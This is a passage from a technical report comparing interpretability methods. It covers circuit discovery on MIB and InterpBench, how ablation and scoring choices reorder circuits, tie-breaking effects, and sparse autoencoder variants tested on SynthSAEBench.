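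On the semi-synthetic model, the metric is AUROC over edges, which equals the probability that a random true edge scores higher than a random other edge. Suppose a method gives two true edges the scores 5 and 2, and three other edges the scores 4, 1 and 0. The true edge scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

On the trained models, the score is the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD), which is based on faithfulness:

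CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

C_k is the circuit made of the fraction k of edges with the largest absolute scores, and f is its faithfulness, which is 1 when the circuit favours the right answer as strongly as the full model does. CMD is the area between the faithfulness curve and the line at 1. The best score is zero, and faithfulness above or below 1 makes the score worse. Mueller and colleagues estimate the area by measuring f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and joining the points with straight lines.

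For example, a random ordering of edges recovers almost nothing until the circuit is very large. If f stays at 0 until the circuit holds half the edges and then rises in a straight line to 1, the area is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, which is the random ordering's score on GPT-2.

The table shows the IOI scores, with ranks in brackets. Tied methods share the average of the places they occupy.

| Method | Known circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, CMD (lower is better) |
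|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 (1) | 0.03 (3.5) | 0.01 (1) |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 (2) | 0.29 (7) | 0.18 (6) |
| EAP, optimal ablation | 0.77 (3) | 0.30 (8) | 0.16 (5) |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 (4) | 0.03 (3.5) | 0.03 (3) |
| EAP, counterfactual ablation | 0.73 (5) | 0.03 (3.5) | 0.15 (4) |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 (6.5) | 0.03 (3.5) | 0.02 (2) |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 (6.5) | 0.42 (10) | 0.69 (10) |
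| Node attribution patching with IG | 0.62 (8) | 0.27 (6) | 0.20 (7) |
| Node attribution patching | 0.30 (9) | 0.38 (9) | 0.33 (8) |
| Exact edge activation patching | 0.28 (10) | 0.02 (1) | 0.49 (9) |
| Random ordering | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

### The main reversal

Exact patching scores 0.28 on the known circuit, below the random ordering, but has the best score on GPT-2, 0.02, where lower is better. EAP with mean ablation is second on the known circuit at 0.78 but far behind the leaders on GPT-2 at 0.29. The order of these two methods clearly reverses, with EAP ahead by 0.50 on the known circuit and exact patching ahead by 0.27 on GPT-2.

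The published table has no error bars, but Mueller and colleagues repeated the CMD evaluation on a second, hidden set of prompts. IOI scores changed by at most 0.02 for GPT-2 and 0.06 for Qwen, so variation between prompts is too small to explain the reversal.

Exact patching leads the next four methods on GPT-2 by only 0.01, which is too small to count. For example, it is far behind EAP with counterfactual ablation on the known circuit but level with it on GPT-2. On Qwen, exact patching is well behind EAP with mean ablation, 0.49 to 0.18, as it is on the known circuit.

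Small differences between methods on the known circuit also call for caution. A random ordering should average an AUROC of 0.5, so its score of 0.44 in the table suggests how far chance can move results on this model. The scores in that column all come from one network with one circuit, and the order of methods varied between models within InterpBench.

### Possible causes

The result for exact patching surprised Mueller and colleagues, because exact patching measures the effects that EAP and EAP-IG only estimate. They suggest two explanations. Exact patching is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples. It also scores each edge separately, and those scores may not predict what happens when many edges are ablated together.

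There is good evidence for the second problem in general. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the effect measured by patching one component combines its own contribution and its interactions with other components. In GPT-2's IOI circuit, heads called name movers normally supply the name, and backup heads take over when they stop working. Ablating the name movers alone therefore changes little. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, measured an effect of 0.14 for the main name movers and 0.74 for their backups. When they held downstream components at their normal values so they could not compensate, the main name movers had the larger effect, 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups.

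But this evidence comes from GPT-2, where exact patching did best. CMD may be insensitive to the problem, since a circuit with 20% of the edges can include both the main heads and the backups, whichever rank higher. Scoring edges separately also can't explain why exact patching falls behind EAP-IG on Qwen, because EAP-IG estimates the effects of single edges too. Mueller and colleagues point out that uniform gradient sampling, which considers many edges at once, is not the top method either.

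Exact patching was run on fewer examples than the other methods, which may well explain the Qwen result. This is a weaker explanation on the known circuit, because that model is by far the smallest and exact patching should need the least compute there. Random error would also push an AUROC towards 0.5, so a score as low as 0.28 suggests a systematic cause. At 0.28, the method ranks a true edge below an edge outside the circuit 72% of the time, and reversing its list would give an AUROC of 0.72, about the same as EAP-IG with inputs. One possibility is that signed scores put true edges with negative effects below edges with no effect. ACDC also measures edges directly and did well on InterpBench, so direct measurement isn't a handicap on semi-synthetic transformers in general.

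It would help to run EAP-IG on the same reduced set of examples and to rank the exact scores by absolute value on the known circuit. Both checks would take little compute.

The fall of EAP with mean ablation is easier to explain. Mueller and colleagues computed CMD by replacing everything outside the circuit with counterfactual values. They expected methods that used the same replacement during discovery to do better, and they were right. AUROC involves no ablation, so that advantage disappears on the known circuit. On CMD, EAP with mean ablation trails the counterfactual version by 0.26 on GPT-2, but by only 0.03 on Qwen and on Llama.

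### Rank correlation

If n methods have no ties, and d is the difference between a method's two ranks, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Mueller and colleagues do not publish rank correlations, so the ones given here were calculated for this report from their published scores, which are rounded to two decimals. The calculation excludes random ordering because it is a control.

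Between the known circuit and GPT-2, exact patching moves nine places in the ranking and contributes 81 to Σd². EAP with mean ablation and EAP with optimal ablation each move five places and contribute 25. The other seven methods together add 34, for a total of 165. With n = 10, the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 165)/990 = 0.

The formula is only approximate when methods tie, as four do on GPT-2. The usual remedy is to calculate the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. This divides the sum of the products of the ranks' deviations from their average (−2.75) by the square root of the product of their summed squared deviations (82 and 77.5):

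ρ = −2.75 / √(82 × 77.5) = −0.03

Rounding matters little. Depending on how the missing decimals would break the ties, the correlation lies between about −0.19 and 0.10.

The next table gives the correlations for all three pairs of models. The last row uses a different score for the trained models, the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), which is the area under the faithfulness curve, ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk. A higher CPR is better, and it has no upper limit, so a circuit can score higher by favouring the right answer more strongly than the full model does.

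| Methods and score | Known circuit and GPT-2 | Known circuit and Qwen | GPT-2 and Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten, CMD | −0.03 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Without exact patching, CMD | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Also without EAP using mean or optimal ablation, CMD | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| All ten, CPR | −0.03 | 0.27 | 0.58 |

### Trained models as a baseline

Across the ten methods, the ranking on the testbed's known circuit correlates at 0.65 with the ranking on Qwen and at −0.03 with the ranking on GPT-2. The GPT-2 result is weaker evidence against the testbed than it may appear, because the rankings on GPT-2 and Qwen correlate at only 0.47, and a testbed can't be expected to predict every trained model's ranking if those rankings differ from each other. The testbed also predicts Qwen's ranking better than GPT-2 does, so a researcher who dismissed the testbed because of the GPT-2 result would have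 to doubt GPT-2 as a guide to Qwen as well.

The baseline depends almost entirely on exact patching. Without that method, GPT-2 and Qwen correlate at 0.89, while the known circuit correlates at 0.35 with GPT-2 and 0.58 with Qwen. Gemma and Llama show the same pattern. Seven methods, not including exact patching, have IOI scores on the known circuit and all four trained models. Across these seven, every pair of trained models correlates at 0.93 or higher, while the known circuit correlates with each of them at only 0.47 to 0.67.

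This fits the plain-language summary of MIB, in which Mueller and colleagues write that some approaches are "consistently more effective across different models and tasks". Most of the methods rank more similarly across trained models than between those models and the testbed. The exception is a method that Mueller and colleagues ran on fewer examples, and it is unclear whether its GPT-2 or its Qwen result is the unusual one.

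A testbed can still lead to a good choice of method when the rank correlation is low. EAP-IG with activations is the best method on the known circuit, and its IOI score is within 0.01 of the best on all four trained models. It does less well on other tasks. On the harder of two sets of school science questions, it scores 0.37 on Llama, worse than the 0.18 for EAP with counterfactual ablation.

### A small sample and two different scores

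Ten methods are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. Two unrelated rankings of ten items would produce a correlation beyond ±0.65 about one time in twenty. The highest correlation in the first row is near that threshold, and the 0.47 between the two trained models could easily arise by chance. The methods also aren't independent. Three are versions of EAP, two are versions of EAP-IG and two score nodes, so a feature shared by one family can change several ranks at once. Removing methods after seeing their results, as in the second and third rows, helps to find the source of the disagreement, but it doesn't show that the remaining agreement would hold for new methods.

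Another difficulty is that columns for two trained models differ only in the model, whereas the column for the known circuit also uses a different score. AUROC depends on the position of every true edge in the list, while CMD depends mostly on the behavior of large circuits. With the ten sizes that Mueller and colleagues chose, the circuits holding 20% and 50% of the edges carry 60% of the weight, and the seven smaller circuits together carry only 15%. The rest falls on the full model, where the distance is always zero. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, make the same criticism of CPR, and note that a random ordering scores about 0.25 because faithfulness must reach 1 when the circuit includes every edge.

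A method could therefore put the true edges near the top but in a poor order and still have an excellent CMD. Some of the extra agreement between trained models may come from their being scored with the same metric. The published table doesn't include CMD for the semi-synthetic model, which would separate the effect of the model from the effect of the metric.

Exact patching's rank on Qwen depends heavily on the metric. It is second worst of the ten methods by CMD but third best by CPR, at 1.21. Mueller and colleagues build a different circuit for each metric. For CPR they take the edges with the highest positive scores first, and for CMD those with the largest absolute scores, including edges that work against the right answer. Exact patching therefore seems to find helpful edges on Qwen reasonably well, but it does poorly when strongly negative edges enter the circuit.

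*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) considers this a fault of CMD, because a method that correctly identifies negative components will include them in its circuits, lower their faithfulness and receive a worse CMD. That can happen when a circuit includes a negative component but not the positive ones it normally offsets. It is not inevitable, though, since EAP-IG with activations also selects edges by absolute score on Qwen and has a CMD of 0.01.

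### Later results on MIB

A 2025 contest added eight circuit methods from three teams. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that there was "no clear winner" and that the best method seemed to depend on the metric. One entry, Isolating Path Effects, measures the effect of a whole path from input to output instead of a single edge. Its CMD for IOI was 0.02 on GPT-2 and 0.57 on Qwen. Its CPR on Qwen was also poor, at 0.35, so sign alone is unlikely to explain its failure there. Exact patching shows much the same split in CMD, which makes it less likely that the gap between the two trained models was an accident of one experiment.

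Matryoshka Attribution, which learns one ordering of components that should work at every circuit size, currently leads MIB's public leaderboard. Arora and colleagues report an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The method does much worse on CMD. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested its released circuits on 12 combinations of model and task and found an average CMD of about 0.92, compared with about 0.24 for their own method, JuntaLearner. A score of 0.92 is worse than a random ordering usually gets, and it arises because the circuits overshoot the full model's preference for the right answer.

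No method submitted to the 2025 contest has a published score on the known circuit, so the comparison between the testbed and trained models still covers only the original ten methods.

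## How the choice of ablation and score reorders circuits

MIB's two scores rank exact patching very differently on Qwen-2.5. Changing the ablation used to compute a score can reorder circuits just as strongly, even for the same model and circuits, which complicates any comparison between testbeds and trained models. In the largest study of the problem, by Geng and colleagues, faithfulness ranked the worse of two circuits higher about twice as often on pretrained models as on InterpBench. The size of that gap, and in one case its direction, depends on the ablation and the score.

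### What the kept components receive

In the notation of Hanna and colleagues, slightly generalised, a component v that stays in the circuit during ablation receives

input to v = Σ [ i·z + (1 − i)·r ]

The sum runs over all edges into v. For each edge, i is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't, z is the signal the edge would carry, and r is the replacement (zero, the signal's average, or its value on another prompt). The signals z come from the ablated run, not the original one, so a kept component with altered inputs passes altered signals to later components, even through edges that belong to the circuit.

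Suppose a kept component outputs max(0, u + w − 5), where the edge carrying u is in the circuit and the edge carrying w is not. On the tested prompt, u is 3 and w is 4, so the intact component outputs 2. Across prompts, w is 4 half the time and 6 the other half. Zero ablation sets w to 0, and the component outputs 0. Mean ablation sets w to 5, a value it never takes, and the component outputs 3. Resampling gives 2 or 4, depending on which prompt supplies w.

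The three ablations also remove different information. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that mean ablation and resampling delete only what varies across the chosen prompts. They preserve anything constant, such as the fact that every IOI sentence calls for a name, whereas zero ablation deletes that too. A circuit must therefore include whatever makes the model produce a name at all to pass under zero ablation, but only has to choose the right name under mean ablation.

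Resampling can also add information. In one task that Miller and colleagues tested, a model has to recall which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model reduces accuracy to chance, about 33%. Resampling the whole model reduces it to 0%, because the replacement activations always come from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport and push the model towards that sport.

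### Published circuits under different ablations

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. The studies differed in the replacement value, in whether they ablated whole components or single edges, and in whether they treated token positions separately. The original study of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. That study mean-ablated whole attention heads outside the circuit, which leaves every connection between the kept heads intact, including those outside the circuit. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the median recovery rose well above 100%. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads.

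A circuit's score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after they are converted to percentages. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 1 on one prompt and 4 on another, and the circuit's is 2 and 3. Averaging first gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Taking the percentage for each prompt first gives 200% and 75%, which average 137.5%. The original analysts averaged first, and the other order gave substantially higher scores. An average of 100% can also hide large errors on individual prompts, as it does in this example and as Miller and colleagues found for the IOI circuit.

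These experiments tested one published circuit at a time, so they show changes in scores but not in the ranking of methods. A second experiment, which bears directly on rankings, used the compiled Tracr model that computes the running fraction of x's, whose correct circuit should be indisputable. One edge in this model, from the input to the attention head, carries only the positions of the tokens. Because positions are the same on every prompt, resampling leaves them unchanged, and the circuit can do without the edge. The circuit does need the edge under zero ablation, which erases the positions.

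Conmy and colleagues used the circuit required under zero ablation as ground truth, but the algorithms they scored against it mostly used resampling. Their scoring therefore penalized an algorithm for correctly dropping the position edge. Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit required under resampling as ground truth, and changed subnetwork probing and HISP to score edges rather than whole components. Those two methods and ACDC then all recovered both Tracr circuits perfectly. The apparent differences between the methods on these models had come from the mismatched ground truth and from comparing component scores with edge scores.

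A testbed's ground truth holds for a particular ablation, so knowing every weight in a model is not enough to determine its correct circuit. A method that uses a different ablation can rank lower for that reason alone. InterpBench is better matched to resampling, because Gupta and colleagues trained its models by swapping activations between inputs.

### Overlap with a reference circuit

Researchers can avoid ablation at the scoring stage by counting how many components or edges a discovered circuit shares with a reference circuit, but this overlap score gives every edge the same weight. Hanna and colleagues showed why this is a problem using subject–verb agreement, where GPT-2 small must continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they held 1,000 edges. They lacked the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP, which the other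 methods ranked highly. Missing one edge in a 1,000-edge circuit lowers the overlap by about 0.1% but can stop the circuit from working.

Hanna and colleagues also ran circuits found for one task on other tasks. Overlap and faithfulness were strongly correlated across pairs of tasks (0.86 when overlap was measured on components), mostly because circuits with almost nothing in common fail on each other's tasks. The relationship did not hold at moderate overlap. For example, the circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming a word's category had a component overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.20 on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so overlap alone could not predict both results.

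The choice of score can reverse the order of EAP and EAP-IG when they are compared by how closely they match the effects that exact patching measures. EAP-IG is closer on every task by the ordinary correlation between scores, but EAP is closer by rank correlation over all edges. Hanna and colleagues explain that most edges in GPT-2 small hardly matter, so this rank correlation mainly reflects the order of irrelevant edges. EAP-IG agrees better with exact patching on roughly the top 50 edges, and its circuits are more faithful.

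### Testing whether faithfulness picks the better circuit

This makes faithfulness look like the better score, but it depends on the ablation. Geng and colleagues tested how often it prefers the worse of two circuits. They compared only circuits of equal size, because a larger circuit usually preserves more of the model's behaviour. Each circuit S gets two scores:

F(S) = −average of KL(model ‖ circuit), over 100 validation prompts

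Q(S) = share of answers on which circuit and model agree, over 100 other prompts

F is faithfulness, computed under resampling, mean or zero ablation. Q measures held-out behaviour and always uses resampling, with signals from three other prompts for each test prompt. Q is scored against the intact model's answer, even when that answer is wrong. For Greater-Than, Q is instead the share of predicted years that are later than the starting year. Faithfulness misranks a pair of circuits if circuit B has a higher Q than circuit W but W has the higher F. Pairs with equal Q stay in the total but never count as misranked.

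Some misranking would occur even if the ablation did no harm, because F compares probabilities and Q compares answers. Suppose the model gives two names probabilities of 55% and 45%. Circuit B gives them 95% and 5%, and circuit W gives them 48% and 52%. B keeps the model's answer and W changes it, so B scores better on Q. But the KL divergence is 0.69 for B and 0.01 for W, so W scores better on F.

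The study covers the four tasks with human-found circuits (IOI, Greater-Than, docstrings and acronyms) and ten InterpBench tasks. For InterpBench, Geng and colleagues took the ten largest circuits that they could reliably convert to their own edge format. The conversion keeps every outgoing edge of every component in the circuit, which makes some circuits far larger, including one that grew from 30 edges to 587.

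Their first test used no discovery algorithms. They replaced from one edge up to 75% of the edges in each reference circuit, then compared the resulting circuits with one another. With resample ablation, faithfulness misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of circuit pairs on the pretrained tasks and 0.7% to 16.3% on the InterpBench tasks. Zero ablation was usually much worse, as on Greater-Than. But when they compared the human-found IOI circuit with its edited versions, zero ablation misranked only 3.9% of pairs, while mean ablation misranked 33.9%.

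Their counts also show that the difference in misranking rates between testbed and pretrained models depends on the ablation. Pooled over tasks, the edited circuits were misranked in 3.1% of InterpBench pairs and 5.7% of pretrained pairs under resampling. Under zero ablation, the two rates were almost equal, at 33% and 32%.

### Misranking among discovered circuits

Geng and colleagues then ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and edgewise subnetwork probing 30 times each on every task, with different discovery prompts, and cut every circuit to the size of the reference circuit. They compared circuits only within the same method. The next table shows the share of circuit pairs that each of three versions of F misranked, pooled over methods. The logit and probability differences measure how strongly a circuit favours right answers over wrong ones.

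| Score | Ablation | InterpBench | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Resampling | 8.7% | 18.0% |
| KL divergence | Mean | 12.0% | 27.6% |
| KL divergence | Zero | 28.9% | 41.2% |
| Logit difference | Resampling | 21.7% | 16.4% |
| Logit difference | Mean | 23.0% | 27.0% |
| Logit difference | Zero | 27.0% | 38.2% |
| Probability difference | Resampling | 7.4% | 17.6% |
| Probability difference | Mean | 10.5% | 30.4% |
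| Probability difference | Zero | 26.9% | 39.9% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that InterpBench understates the problem in pretrained models. Eight of the nine rows support this, but in the ninth, which uses the common combination of logit difference and resampling, InterpBench has the higher rate.

Ties explain part of the gap in the first row. About 38% of the InterpBench pairs have equal Q, compared with 15% of the pretrained pairs. Excluding ties raises the rates to 14.0% for InterpBench and 21.3% for the pretrained models, so the pretrained rate is about 1.5 times the InterpBench rate instead of twice.

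Most of the misrankings under resampling are also small. On the pretrained tasks, the median loss in Q from following faithfulness was 0.67 percentage points, or 2 answers out of 300 for a task with one answer per prompt. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs lost 5 points or more, compared with 2 of 1,310 on InterpBench. Many of the misranked pairs might change order on a new set of test prompts, so the rates under resampling partly measure noise in Q. Zero ablation produced larger errors, with 506 of 2,192 misranked pretrained pairs losing at least 5 points.

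### The reversal by method

Splitting the KL results by method reveals a reversal.

| Method | InterpBench, resampling | Pretrained, resampling | InterpBench, mean | Pretrained, mean | InterpBench, zero | Pretrained, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 2.5% | 24.4% | 2.4% | 46.2% | 5.7% | 37.6% |
| EAP | 7.2% | 15.9% | 10.8% | 23.1% | 29.5% | 44.1% |
| ACDC | 8.4% | 20.6% | 25.6% | 25.2% | 51.9% | 39.9% |
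| Edgewise probing | 16.2% | 13.2% | 15.4% | 18.8% | 38.9% | 42.9% |

Under resample ablation, EAP-IG has the lowest misranking rate on InterpBench and the highest on pretrained models, while edgewise probing ranks better on pretrained models than on InterpBench. The rank correlation between the methods' misranking rates on InterpBench and on pretrained models is −0.8. It is −0.4 under mean ablation and 0.2 under zero ablation. Under zero ablation, EAP-IG has the lowest rate on both InterpBench and pretrained models.

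These rates measure how well faithfulness sorts the circuits that one method produced, not how good those circuits are, so they depend on how much the circuits differ. On seven of the ten InterpBench tasks, EAP-IG's circuits matched the model on 100% of answers to two decimal places, which left almost nothing to misrank. All of its misranked pairs under resampling came from two tasks, and on one of them its rate was 21%, the highest of any method.

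The low rate for edgewise probing on pretrained models has a similar explanation. Its circuits for the acronym task vary widely, with one pair differing by 66 points in Q, and large differences are easier to detect. The acronym task supplies a quarter of edgewise probing's pairs but only 6 of EAP-IG's 1,254. Without that task, edgewise probing and EAP both have rates of about 16%, and EAP-IG still has the highest at 24.5%. A researcher who uses faithfulness to choose among EAP-IG runs on GPT-2 small should therefore expect more errors than InterpBench suggests, but this doesn't mean EAP-IG is a worse method there.

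Average Q is a more direct comparison of the circuits themselves. The InterpBench column below averages the ten tasks.

| Method | InterpBench | IOI | Greater-Than | Docstring | Acronym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 99.95% | 98.07% | 99.70% | 34.50% | 83.00% |
| Edgewise probing | 98.22% | 85.58% | 99.79% | 37.19% | 33.12% |
| ACDC | 97.85% | 94.72% | 98.69% | 35.99% | 85.50% |
| EAP | 86.68% | 90.47% | 95.79% | 27.93% | 84.26% |

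EAP-IG leads on all ten InterpBench tasks but on only one of the four pretrained tasks, where no other method leads consistently either. This is weaker evidence of a reversal than it sounds. On Greater-Than, EAP-IG trails by only 0.09 points, and several of its InterpBench leads are also tiny, including one of 0.03 points. On the acronym task, the averages for EAP-IG, ACDC and EAP rest on only 4, 6 and 6 distinct circuits. The docstring gap is larger, at 2.7 points, but every method does badly on that task, as does the human-found circuit, at 34%.

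EAP's low average on InterpBench comes mainly from two tasks, where it scored 59% and 26%. Geng and colleagues used KL divergence as the discovery objective there. With this objective, EAP produces no useful scores if it takes its gradient at the clean prompt. Its last place may therefore be due more to the objective than to the method or the models.

### Restoring the intact signals

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking partly to context distortion, the change in inputs to the kept components. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs, half from each group of tasks. In every pair, the better circuit scored at least 0.5 points higher on Q, but faithfulness ranked it lower on both the validation and the test prompts. They left both circuits unchanged, restored the intact model's signals on some of the excluded edges, and checked whether faithfulness then ranked the better circuit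 higher.

They grouped the excluded edges by the component that receives them, then restored random selections of these groups. They tried ten selections at each of five sizes, from 80% of the groups down to 5%. A selection succeeded if it corrected the order on both the validation prompts and the test prompts. At least one selection succeeded in 96 of the 100 cases. In 60 cases, a selection of 5% of the groups was enough, which typically meant restoring 17 edges into a single component.

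The experiment shows that a small change in context can decide which circuit looks more faithful, but it is less clear that context distortion causes most misranking. Each pair had up to 50 chances to be corrected, and Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls. A useful test would run the same search on correctly ranked pairs and count how often restoring intact signals gives the worse circuit the higher faithfulness score. If that happened nearly as often, the 96 corrections would mostly show that close rankings are easy to flip. Restored signals can also supply information that the circuit could not have computed by itself.

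### Held-out behaviour as a standard

The whole study relies on Q to determine which circuit is better, but Q also uses resampling. A circuit can score high on Q because it tolerates resampled signals, which is the same fault the study tests for in F. So the rise in misranking from 18.0% under resampling to 41.2% under zero ablation shows that the two ablations order circuits differently, but not which order is closer to the truth.

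InterpBench allows a partial check, because its true circuits are known. On nine of the ten tasks, EAP-IG's circuits had a higher average Q than the true circuit that Gupta and colleagues built in, and on the tenth they tied. These scores may still be right about behaviour, because the converted circuits are so large that a discovered one can contain the important edges and still have room for others that help preserve the model's behaviour under resampling. But the result does confirm that Q measures behaviour and not mechanism, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. Scoring the same circuits by how many of the built-in edges they contain would provide a standard that doesn't depend on Q's ablation.

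### Method rankings on one trained model

The choice of ablation can also change how discovery methods rank within a single trained model. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) ran six methods on IOI in GPT-2 small and scored the circuits in three ways. The first two columns give faithfulness when signals from the corrupted prompt or zeros replace everything outside the circuit. The third gives the overlap between each method's top components and the 15 attention heads that human analysts identified, calculated as the number in both sets divided by the number in either.

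| Method | Corrupted-prompt signals | Zero ablation | Overlap with human-found heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.000 | 0.883 | 0.429 |
| EAP-IG | 1.000 | 0.698 | 0.429 |
| EAP-GP | 1.000 | 0.217 | 0.500 |
| CD-T | 0.894 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| IBCircuit | 0.490 | 0.709 | 0.200 |
| ACDC | 0.208 | 0.039 | 0.071 |

EAP-GP is a version of EAP-IG that follows a curved path between the two prompts. CD-T splits every activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and traces the relevant part through the model. IBCircuit learns a mask using clean prompts alone. EAP-GP ties for first when ablation uses corrupted-prompt signals, falls to fifth under zero ablation and comes first on overlap. CD-T ranks fourth with corrupted-prompt signals, first under zero ablation and last on overlap. The rank correlation is only 0.21 between the two faithfulness columns and −0.32 between zero ablation and overlap.

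Each result comes from a single random seed, and Seth and colleagues say they don't intend to establish a general ranking. ACDC's last place on both faithfulness scores partly reflects the fixed circuit size they imposed on it. CD-T's zero overlap is weaker evidence against it than it looks, because 12 of its top 15 components are MLPs and the human-found list contains only attention heads. Still, the gap for EAP-GP, from 1.000 to 0.217, is too large to be rounding or a near tie.

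The choice of ablation also affects comparisons between models. Seth and colleagues ran EAP-IG on IOI in six language models. With corrupted-prompt signals, its circuits scored at least 0.91 in every model, including 1.000 in Gemma 2 and 0.977 in Microsoft's 2.8-billion-parameter Phi-2. Under zero ablation, the score fell to 0.244 in Gemma 2 and rose to 1.000 in Phi-2.

### Tie-breaking and comparisons that hold

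Small choices can change a comparison between circuits even after the circuits have been extracted. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They compared circuits from an ordinary model with circuits from one in which 75% of the weights were zero. For each circuit they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections, and the two models' lists overlapped by 0.666 on average. By this measure, the models appeared to solve the task in much the same way.

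But many heads had the same number of connections, and the software broke ties by the order in which it listed the heads. If 100 heads tie in both models, this rule picks the same ten each time and gives an overlap of 1. Picking ten at random from each gives an overlap of about 0.05. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the average overlap fell from 0.666 to 0.028, with the circuits and scores unchanged. Overlap between groups of connections was 0.163, close to their random baseline of 0.155.

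Other comparisons in the same experiment were mostly stable. Sheng and Fu ranked three ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning by the size of the resulting circuits. For each of three definitions of a circuit, the order stayed the same when they repeated the extraction or changed how they represented the inputs to attention heads. For one definition, it changed when they raised the allowed loss after ablation from 0.04 to 0.08. They recommend reporting the extraction rule, the threshold, the tie-breaking rule and a random baseline alongside any claim about a circuit.

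## Sparse autoencoder variants on synthetic features and on language models

Researchers test sparse autoencoders (SAEs), like circuit discovery methods, both on synthetic data with known features and on language models with indirect scores. Rankings from the two kinds of test agree more closely for SAEs than for circuit discovery methods. On SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs recover the true features best and Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct activations best, and results on Google's Gemma 2 2B are consistent with this. The clearest reversal involves an earlier, much smaller synthetic test, in which Matching Pursuit SAEs recovered structure that every other design missed but then did worse than those designs on Gemma 2.

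### How the variants differ

Most SAE variants rebuild an activation as â = Df + b and differ in how they compute the latents f or in what training penalises. The standard L1 SAE sets negative values to zero (the ReLU function) and minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The penalty depends on the total strength of the latents, so it limits their number only indirectly. It also makes them too weak. If a single latent with a unit-length direction accounts for an input of strength 3, training minimises (3 − f)² + λf, which gives f = 3 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the latent's value is 2.5 instead of 3.

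Newer designs control the number of active latents more directly. TopK keeps the k largest values on each input. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch, averaging k per input, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, leaving values above it unchanged and setting the rest to zero. Its training penalizes the number of active latents.

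Feature absorption can occur in all of these designs. Suppose "dog" and "golden retriever" have perpendicular directions d₁ and d₂, and every golden retriever input contains d₁ + d₂. An SAE with one latent for each direction needs two active latents to reconstruct such an input. It needs only one if it learns a "golden retriever" latent that points along (d₁ + d₂)/√2 and keeps the "dog" latent off on golden retriever inputs. The reconstruction is just as good, but the "dog" latent no longer detects every dog.

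Matryoshka SAEs discourage this by summing several reconstruction losses. In SynthSAEBench, these losses measure reconstruction from the first 128 latents alone, the first 512, the first 2,048 and all 4,096. If the "dog" latent is among the first 128 and the "golden retriever" latent comes later, the first 128 reconstruct golden retriever activations best when "dog" fires on them too. The later latent then only has to add d₂. Overall reconstruction is worse, because the early latents cannot specialise in whatever would help the full set most.

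Matching Pursuit SAEs replace the encoder with a search. The search starts from the residual r₀ = a, finds the latent direction w with the largest dot product with the residual, and subtracts that latent's contribution:

rₜ₊₁ = rₜ − (w · rₜ)w

It repeats this k times, and the reconstruction is the sum of everything it subtracted. Ordinary SAEs choose all their latents in a single iteration. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that this distinguishes them from classical methods for this problem, which include Matching Pursuit.

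### The SynthSAEBench generator

To make one activation, the SynthSAEBench generator draws a random number for each of its 16,384 features, with slight correlations between the numbers, and switches on the features whose numbers exceed their thresholds. The thresholds set how often each feature fires, from 40% of inputs for the most common to 0.05% for the rarest. Each active feature then receives a strength that averages between 4 and 5.

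The generator then applies a hierarchy of 128 feature trees, each with one root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. It turns off any feature whose parent is off. If several siblings are on, it keeps one at random, because siblings represent mutually exclusive concepts, such as dog and bird. A child's strength also rises and falls with its parent's. The activation is the weighted sum of the active features' directions.

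The activations have only 768 dimensions, so the features overlap. A feature's cosine similarity with its closest neighbour averages about 0.15, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means pointing the same way. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would have about this much overlap if it represented a billion features.

They train SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because they expect SAEs on language models to also have fewer latents than features. An SAE this small can't give every feature its own latent, and training rewards latents that mix several features.

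### Two scores for feature recovery

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures whether the latents point in the right directions. It pairs each latent with a different true feature, choosing the pairs that give the highest total, and averages their absolute cosine similarities:

MCC = (1/4096) Σ |wⱼ · dᵢ|

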